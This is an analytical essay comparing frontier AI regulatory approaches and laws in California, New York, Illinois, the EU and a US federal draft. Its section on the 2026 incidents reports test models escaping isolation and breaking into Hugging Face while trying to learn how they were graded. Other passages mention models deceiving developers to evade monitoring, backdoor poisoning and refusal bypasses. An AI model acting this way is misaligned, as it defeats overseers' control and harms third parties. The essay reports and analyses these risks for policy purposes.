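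Supporters of capability-based rules accept marginal risk as a measure. An experiment can estimate it by comparing novices who have a model with novices who have only a search engine. Supporters disagree with Casado about what to do before there are results. He would leave developers free until someone shows that a model adds danger, while Anderljung and Korinek would place duties on any developer whose model *could* have dangerous capabilities. Casado's rule still requires someone to run the experiment, and the developer, who has the best access to the model, has little reason to do it.

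### What the position would enact

Opponents of rules on research can still support new laws. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that Congress confirm that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law apply when AI is involved. A landlord whose software turned away tenants because of their race would be as liable as one who did it in person. The Justice Department and other agencies would look for gaps in existing law, and Congress would fill them where evidence of marginal risk justified it. Agencies would also get the money and technical staff to bring cases.

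Ng gave two examples of regulating harmful uses in a 2024 essay for TIME. The US Senate had passed the Defiance Act, on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and the Federal Trade Commission had acted against fake product reviews. Neither measure depends on how much compute went into the model.

Other parts of the a16z plan would apply before any harm occurs. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. For users aged 13 to 17, providers would have to offer parents controls such as time limits and explain that the system is neither a person nor a licensed therapist. Providers would also need procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. These duties would apply to companies that offer a product to the public, including careful ones.

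For catastrophic risks, a16z suggests that a federal office identify and test dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to evade human control. It does not propose requiring developers to submit their models or to hold back those that test badly. It also argues that AI adds no net new risk of hacking because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. Ng is more cautious. He expects defenders to have the advantage in general, but he told the Senate forum that a hostile government with advanced AI could find holes in a regional bank's systems that the bank could not find itself.

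The roadmap accepts some disclosure by developers, which it compares to the nutrition label on food. A developer would have to state:

- who built the model
- when it came out and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and whether it handles text, images or other material
- the languages it supports
- its license or terms of service

None of these items concerns danger, so a developer that found its model helps novices make weapons could fill in the whole label truthfully without disclosing that finding. The firm says the label is meant to help customers choose between products, and it warns that broader mandates would burden startups and might violate the US Constitution.

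Ng and Howard would ask for more. Ng wants government agencies, academics and journalists to be able to get information from any company that delivers content to a very large audience. He points out that YouTube's employees tuned its recommendation system to keep people watching, mostly unaware that it was amplifying hateful material. He would also impose stricter duties on applications that reach more people, since a chatbot with 100 million users can do more damage than a trial with 100. Howard would require companies to disclose when they are about to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks and audits before some kinds of connection.

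Some of these plans still need a threshold for models. The a16z label would exempt "less powerful models", so someone would have to define them. Howard suggested in 2024 that California rewrite SB 1047 to cover deployed systems instead of models, but only systems whose models together exceed a compute threshold. Both plans would use a capability-based trigger to limit what the rule covers, but would attach the duty to something other than training.

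The roadmap would also have Congress take the lead on regulating model development, while states would keep the power to punish harmful uses within their borders. Because a16z asks Congress to require so little of developers, developers would likely face few rules on model development at either level.

The case for regulating uses has influenced at least one important decision. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that the bill ignored whether anyone would use a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Strange Loop Canon, a blog that welcomed this reasoning, quotes his veto message at length. He also said in the message that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is closer to the other side's view.

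### Texas House Bill 1709

A rule on uses can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue this using the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen US states have proposed bills with the same basic framework.

HB 1709 was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating. It covered any system that makes decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to, or terms for, opportunities and services such as jobs, loans, insurance, health care and schooling. Companies that developed, distributed or used such a system would have had to write a risk management plan and an "algorithmic impact assessment". The bill exempted users classed as small businesses under federal rules.

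Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this might be sensible for a bank whose software approves or refuses loans. The trouble comes from the definition of a decision, which took in the smaller choices that lead up to a final one. They work through the example of a business that wants to hire someone:

1. The business advertises the job on social media. The site's algorithm determines which users see the advertisement, and so who is likely to apply. The business may therefore need a plan and an assessment for its use of social media.
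2. It asks a language model to help draft the job description. If the wording differs from what the manager would have written, it could affect who applies, and the business may need to assess that use as well.

No applicant has yet been turned down, and the business has not used AI to choose among them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mistakenly call the employer in their example a small business, which the exemption would probably have covered, but the example works for a larger company. They admit that a court might have found such a reading absurd, but a company deciding whether to let its staff use AI would have had to risk a court accepting it.

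A rule on frontier developers would have applied to perhaps five to ten US companies, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. HB 1709 would have reached hospitals, insurers, universities and large employers of every kind, few of which could answer technical questions about a model that someone else had trained. If 5,000 of these organizations each wrote four 20-hour assessments a year, the work would total 400,000 hours. A safety rule would take that much labor only if ten developers each assigned about 20 full-time employees to it. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a light duty on many organizations can take more labor than a heavy duty on a few.

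Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect people to experiment less if every use needs paperwork, because senior managers will decide which uses to allow and an employee with a good idea will be less likely to try it. They draw on the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries benefit from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through the economy, which tends to go better when many people try it in their own way.

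Defenders of use-based regulation can answer that HB 1709 was badly drafted and doesn't refute the principle. The bill fails the standard in Perault's article, which is that new laws should address risks supported by evidence and bring benefits greater than their costs. Perault would also enforce existing laws first. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race already breaks the law, whether or not it uses software. A legislature could increase the penalty or hire more investigators without requiring anyone to assess a job advertisement.

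This is a good answer for a law that applies only when somebody does something harmful. HB 1709 lacked a strictly harm-based trigger because it applied to a whole category of uses, harmful or not. But some who favor regulating uses also want rules for whole categories. LeCun told the British parliamentarians that regulation is needed "whenever AI is deployed and may have a big impact on people's rights". That standard is close to the "material impact" test in HB 1709, and a legislature that adopted it would have the same difficulty deciding which small choices count. Ng wants underwriting software to be fair and medical devices to be safe, which also means checking products before they hurt anyone. But he names specific products, so a company can much more easily tell whether the rule applies to it.

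Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that legislators who regulate uses in advance have to foresee them, a problem better drafting would not solve because people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models. A use-based rule also places few duties on the developer, the only company that could fix a fault arising in training. If a model tried to blackmail or defraud the person using it, a duty on that person would be pointless. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think some rules on uses may be warranted, but would not start with them when regulating frontier AI.

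### After the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated system, gone online and broken into Hugging Face, where developers store and share code. Digital Journal's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026) describes the growing concern that followed. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part and were trying to find out how the company was grading them.

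The models had not been released to the public. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, conclude that the law must also cover development and testing. The incident is hard to reconcile with Howard's 2023 claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, but it fits better with his 2024 essay. There he defined deployment as running a system that uses a model, inside the company or outside, and noted that a developer may deploy a model during training if it connects the model to external systems to evaluate it. By that definition, OpenAI's test was a deployment, and a rule on deployment could have covered it.

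The principle still holds under Howard's definition, but researchers lose much of the freedom that LeCun wants for them. Developers now routinely test models by giving them tools and letting them act, so a rule on internal deployment would govern a large part of their daily work. A rule that exempted research and development would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

Some prominent opponents of new rules did not change their minds. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that existing computer security laws are probably sufficient, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026). His view carries some weight because his company was the victim, although the company also depends on developers' freedom to share models. Breaking into a company's systems is already a crime, but US computer crime law mainly targets people who do it on purpose. MacCarthy and Beier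 blame OpenAI for inadequate controls and monitoring, which is carelessness, and do not suggest that anyone told the models to attack.

Ng told Bloomberg TV in September that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. In *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Constantin (2026) notes that Ng's position had changed little since 2023. She disputes part of it because her publication had looked into the latest wave of warnings and found people imitating one another, with no sign of a coordinated campaign.

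In November, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the greatest nationwide risk from cyberattacks lies with a few hundred infrastructure operators and their shared suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators*. Its plan would have company chiefs lead an effort to protect them with AI. This fits the firm's view that society should protect likely targets and leave model development alone. Hugging Face, a software company, might not count as a critical operator.

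The technology writer Ben Lorica goes further toward regulating developers. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) says the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low and prefers by default to govern applications through each industry's existing laws. He still supports security requirements for training environments, which he considers basic hygiene after the recent incidents. He would also have developers monitor their agents for unauthorized activity, report serious incidents involving internal models and give independent evaluators meaningful access.

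Lorica remains doubtful about a ban on recursive self-improvement because he does not see how a law would define it. For instance, it is unclear whether a coding agent making a training program run faster would count. He accepts short delays to complete safety testing. Two items on his list, incident reports and outside evaluators with real access to the company, also appear in Amodei's outline.

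## The case for regulating large developers as companies

Security at a training site and monitoring of AI agents depend as much on how a company runs itself as on what any one of its models can do. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose binding duties for the large companies developing the most powerful AI, covering all of their risky activities.

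### A trigger based on research spending

Their sample statute first defines an activity: developing or training advanced AI models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim that a model will handle a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason or adapt at least as well as a typical person. A "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on that activity in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

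The definition of the activity leaves out specialized AI. A bank could spend $2 billion on software that detects card fraud and have no duties under the law, because the software does only one job. Because the definition includes the word "plans", a startup that raised $3 billion in January and budgeted half of it for general-purpose AI research that year would be covered before it had trained anything.

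Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this wording only as an illustration. Legislators could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or require a company to meet either or both of the two measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any version to need updating less often than a threshold for models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products. Legislators without technical training can also understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods. A high threshold spares startups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a few companies. A spending trigger also gives developers no reason to avoid testing, because the test results don't change how much a company has spent.

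Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixed approach, in which a fact about one model brings all of a company's risky activities under the law. For example, a statute could apply to any developer that has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, or spent $100 million on compute to train one. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step.

Two proposals from 2026 use facts about both models and companies to decide which developers to cover. ARI's blueprint uses a compute test and a $100 million spending test. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review Anthropic's criteria at least once a year.

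The paper leaves open how strict the duties should be. At a minimum, developers would disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter law might also require a chief risk officer who reports to the board of directors. Under the strictest version, the government would supervise developers as it does nuclear power plants, with operating licenses, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

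### Banks, insurers and drugs

US law regulates many banks and insurers as companies. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Drug regulation, by contrast, applies primarily to each drug rather than to its manufacturer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan trace the difference to whether a company's later conduct can make its product dangerous. A bank account that was safe on Monday may be at risk on Tuesday if the bank's traders lose its capital overnight, but a pill usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, even if the manufacturer becomes careless. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, whereas financial products change quickly.

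Supporters of regulating large developers as companies think frontier AI is more like banking. A developer that runs a model for hundreds of millions of people has to keep defending it against new ways of getting around its refusals and against instructions hidden in web pages. Someone may also have planted text in the training data that makes the model malfunction months later, when it encounters a particular cue. A model that passed every test in March could be unsafe by June if the developer stopped watching for attacks. Since businesses and government agencies would depend on the same system, an attack could do great damage even if the model contained no information about weapons.

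The comparison with banks works less well for open-weight models. The developer can't control a downloaded copy, so it is more like a pill than a bank account. If the danger lies in published weights, checking the model before publication will do more good than supervising the company for years afterwards. A legislature can use both methods, as in finance, where consumer protection laws govern some products alongside the rules for banks.

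ARI also supports the banking model. It proposes that a dedicated government team examine each developer's safety practices, with these examinations modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, the executive branch is considering another idea from finance, a self-regulatory organization that would make rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, but could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

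### Risks that no rule about a single model reaches

If a developer discovers a much better way to train models but guards the secret badly, a foreign government could steal it and train a powerful model without access to any of the developer's own. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules on how the developer handles its models would not prevent this. Legislators would also struggle to regulate the secret directly, because a statute that described dangerous algorithms in advance might give an adversary valuable information.

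Insiders are another danger. An employee could sabotage the systems that keep a company's models under control, or secretly take over the process for detecting dangerous behavior, which would make every later test result suspect. Management could also abandon an internal control, for instance by disbanding a committee with the power to stop a release. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has already walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years.

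Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Both might pass separate tests, but the agent could get the missing knowledge from the weaker model. Many copies of a small model working in parallel might likewise do what one copy cannot. Developers already run models in large numbers, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A flaw can also spread if a model that works against its developer's intentions helps train other models or monitor the company's security.

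Placing duties on the company also avoids a drafting problem. If a law requires a report on each new model, someone must decide whether a retrained model, or an old one connected to new tools, counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything they are training, storing or using, and also whenever they make a major decision that could sharply increase capability or risk.

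Anthropic's framework includes duties of this kind. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, covering the models they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. They would also maintain a security program for the whole development environment and regularly test its defenses against insiders and the theft of algorithmic secrets. ARI would give developers four business days to disclose any significant change in how far they have automated their research.

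These risks make a strong case for company-wide duties but a weaker one for a company-based trigger, because a mixed law can impose the same duties. The two designs differ when a company spends heavily without training any single model above the compute threshold, for example by running many mid-sized models or giving its models more computing time per problem after training. ARI's compute test would exempt that company, while the $1 billion spending test would cover it.

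### Small firms, affiliates and foreign developers

Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic thresholds based on company size. They cite DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a very influential model, and note that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. Size thresholds could also cover large companies in other industries that are only exploring AI.

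The sample statute mostly excludes those outsiders, because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI. But it would still impose no duties on a small developer that spent $200 million a year and found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread far behind the frontier, although they say the leading companies would still need special rules because their models would pose distinctive risks. A separate rule might cover the companies behind the frontier if there were few enough of them. If there were too many, a government might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They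 also cautiously suggest a backup rule for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities. That rule could cover the $200 million company, but it would give the company a reason not to look for such capabilities.

A company spending $1.2 billion might also try to evade a spending threshold by dividing the work among four affiliates that spend $300 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, labor law can treat related businesses as one employer, and banking regulators consider who controls a company. With so few firms at the frontier, a regulator would probably notice the split.

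Deciding which costs count toward the threshold is harder. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if the rules counted only complete training runs and left out discarded attempts. It recommends counting all of a project's costs and requiring itemized accounts. It would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that hiring safety researchers would not push a company over the threshold. This exemption would give developers a reason to label ordinary research as safety work, so an auditor would have to check the labels.

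Startups that build on other companies' models face a different problem. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the firm, explains that a startup adapting an open-weight model for lawyers may be unable to find out how much the original model cost to train. The accounting principles would exclude the cost of existing open resources, so the startup would count only its own spending. This makes the total practical to calculate, but it also makes it easier for a small company with a powerful model to stay below the threshold.

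A US regulator can do little to inspect or fine a foreign company that publishes its model weights and has no staff, property or sales in the United States, however much the company spends. a16z argues that restricting American developers would therefore slow them down without stopping criminals, who can download a foreign model. Capability-based rules have the same weakness, whereas a law against harmful use can at least punish an American who misuses the model. But the argument applies mainly to misuse, because foreign models do not make an American developer's secrets safer from theft or its systems safer from sabotage.

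Finally, a threshold may discourage growth. A fixed compliance cost gives companies little reason to stay below a high threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company crossing the $1 billion threshold would pay the equivalent of about 1% of its research budget. Companies would have more reason to stay below the threshold if the duties could delay a release.

### Revenue or research spending

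If legislators must have a size threshold, a16z prefers one based on revenue. Sales show that people are using a product, and a company with large sales can usually afford lawyers. The Center for Data Innovation notes that California's strictest rules apply only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

Even this can affect very young companies. a16z mentions one with few employees that reached an annual run rate (its latest monthly sales multiplied by 12) of $500 million after about 15 months, and worries that such a company would bear the same burden as Google. However, run rate overstates a growing company's sales over the past year. If monthly sales rose steadily from zero to that level over 15 months, the last 12 months' sales would total about $317 million, so a test based on actual annual revenue would give the company more time.

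A more serious weakness is that a company can do a great deal of frontier research before it sells anything. Ilya Sutskever, a former leader of OpenAI's research, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Investors valued it at $32 billion the next year, when it had no revenue and no product, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Nvidia later took a substantial stake, and SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). By August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion and seemed close to showing its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

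A revenue test would exempt a company like SSI for as long as it had no sales, but a research-spending test could cover it much sooner. If SSI spent the $7 billion evenly on covered research over less than seven years, it would exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold every year. The choice of test also matters to a16z, which 机器之心 lists among SSI's backers.

Joining the two measures with "or" covers more companies than either does alone, as these invented examples illustrate:

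| Company | AI revenue per year | General-purpose AI research per year | Over $500 million in revenue? | Over $1 billion in research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | $0 | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| Seller of a coding assistant built on an open-weight model | $600 million | $100 million | Yes | No |
| Small laboratory with a cheap training method | $0 | $200 million | No | No |

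Anthropic has favored "or" since at least July 2025. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Anthropic's 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million but kept $1 billion for research. If the law used "and" instead, it would exempt all three companies in the table.

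Revenue is generally easier to check than research spending, since companies already record their sales for tax purposes. That advantage shrinks if the law counts only revenue from AI. A search company that uses a model to improve its results would have to estimate how much of its advertising income came from using the model. Research spending needs a similar estimate when the same chips train new models and serve customers. But a research spending threshold can cover a company that never sells access to its models and uses them only internally, for example to trade on financial markets.

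## Who is covered by the laws now in force

California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which developers their laws cover and revenue to decide how much to require of each. None of the three counts research spending, so a company with a huge research budget and no sales has only light duties. The European Union also uses compute, but its regulators can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it. California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

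### From a reporting order to disclosure laws

The figure of 10²⁶ operations entered US policy through an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. A company using more computation than that to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order gave the government no power to stop a release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

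SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, would have gone much further. Developers of models that exceeded both its compute and cost thresholds would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down completely and a yearly outside audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of certain disasters costing at least $500 million. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $300 million, the maximum penalties would have been $30 million and $90 million.

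Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it ignored how people would use a model and warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes SB 53 as narrower than earlier proposals, which would have included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. The law kept the 10²⁶ threshold despite his warning, but it mainly requires developers to disclose what they do.

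New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became milder in a similar way. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. In March 2026 she signed the amended version, which closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. A developer's first violation can cost it up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

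Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Even so, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Such laws cost little to comply with, but they also change less of what the largest developers do.

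### Four laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic trigger** | Training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same compute threshold | Same compute threshold | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU |
| **Trigger for heavier duties** | Also more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | A model with more than 10²⁵ operations (rebuttable), or designation by the European Commission |
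| **Main duties of the most heavily regulated** | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; assess catastrophic risk | Similar, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Similar, plus a disclosure statement and yearly outside audits | Document and test models, reduce serious risks, keep models secure |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
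| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The state laws combine a capability-based trigger, which uses compute as a proxy, with an entity-based one. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a company that has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer". California includes affiliates' revenue in that total. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an affiliate by control, which includes parent companies,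 subsidiaries and companies under the same owner. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the heavier duties by splitting up its business. It also means that a small laboratory could become a "large frontier developer" as soon as a big corporation buys it.

A large developer's framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its model weights, and makes decisions about using its models internally. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each developer still decides how much of that risk is acceptable, although Koessler and colleagues wanted regulators to decide.

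The framework also covers only the developer's frontier models. A large developer can leave out a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic's chief architect has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that figure.

The incident reporting rules in these laws come closest to a harm-based trigger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, but also include cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The wording matters in cases like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody died, so a developer in that position would have to decide whether the attack had caused a loss that counts under the definition, or whether its models had deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. If it decided that neither had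 happened, it could conclude that it had nothing to report.

New York has added a form of registration. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large frontier developers to have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This resembles a license, but the company has to supply information about its ownership and business, not prove that its models are safe. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Over a year that is $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

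Illinois's audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audits the law's most significant difference from the other two. The auditor must know about frontier safety and have no financial conflicts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report. Such an audit can expose a developer that ignores its own framework, but a developer with an undemanding framework could still pass. ARI sees much the same weakness in the state laws.

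### How the EU decides which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some free, open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties.

The Act applies heavier duties to models with "systemic risk". Its main test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and compute serves only as evidence of capability. The law presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

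The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. For instance, training might have gone badly and produced a model far weaker than expected for the compute used. The Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons.

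The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations, based on factors including the model's size, data, test results, ability to use tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. Designation partly solves the problem of small but dangerous models, but it makes coverage harder to predict than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in the United States, which a company can check with simple arithmetic. A company that sells a popular small model in Europe cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate it.

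A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Following the code is an accepted way to show compliance, and companies that decline must show it by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter sets the reporting deadlines that the Act leaves out. A developer should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days; a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days; a death within ten days; and serious damage to someone's health or property within 15 days. California allows up to 15 days for all of these unless somebody is in imminent danger.

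In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to July 24, and the omnibus took effect three days later. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Makers of AI built into already regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes, so companies building those models got no extra time.

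The omnibus also prohibits systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they can cover a system even if nobody designed it to produce such material, as long as the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. These rules have a harm-based trigger and apply even to small companies and small models.

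The Commission began enforcing the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, as it had announced, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The developers' duties had applied for a year, but the Commission could not penalize violations until then. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

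The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections, have the model taken off the market and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

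The attack on Hugging Face happened a few weeks before these powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active. It's unclear how much the Office could have demanded even with these powers, because the Act's duties generally apply to models already on the market, and OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

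### Congress and the state laws

Preemption occurs when a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Developers would rather follow one law than fifty, but they also gain if the national law is weaker than the state laws it replaces, or if Congress removes the state laws without replacing them.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump addressed state AI laws in an executive order that December. In March 2026 the White House released a framework of policies it considers "minimally burdensome". *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes the framework as a basis for a federal standard that would preempt state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress to act.

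In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It takes most of its duties and the 10²⁶ threshold from the state laws, but differs from them in several ways that the Future of Privacy Forum sets out:

- A company would count as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. The state laws have no minimum for the basic duties.
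- Developers would have to report some incidents in which nobody had come to harm, but the definition leaves out models that deceive their developers. The deadlines match California's.
- Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A violation that lasted 100 days could therefore cost $100 million.
- Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" within a year, and again every six months. It would judge whether their efforts to reduce catastrophic risk were adequate as well as whether they complied with the law.

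The last item would fill the gap in Illinois's audits. The government would license the auditors and could order extra audits after an incident. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system would work there.

The draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still regulate what happens after deployment and enforce generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most, but finds its effect on some other laws unclear. A state could probably keep a law that requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines. If a state required companies to train a model differently so that it stopped giving harmful advice to children, a court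 would have to decide whether that regulates development or deployment.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted the draft or any other binding law for frontier developers, so the state laws remain the main AI-specific rules for these companies in the United States.

### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies offer models in all three states and in the EU. Summit has $20 billion in revenue and trained its model with 3×10²⁶ operations. Sprout has $40 million in revenue and used 2×10²⁶. Echo has $2 billion in revenue and made a small model by distillation, which means training it on the answers of a larger model, here one owned by another company.

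| Regime | Summit | Sprout | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | All duties | Basic duties | None |
| New York, from 2027 | All duties | Basic duties | None |
| Illinois, from 2027 | All duties, with audits from 2028 | Basic duties, no audit | None |
| EU | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption | General-purpose duties, more if designated |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | All duties, with licensed verification | None | None |

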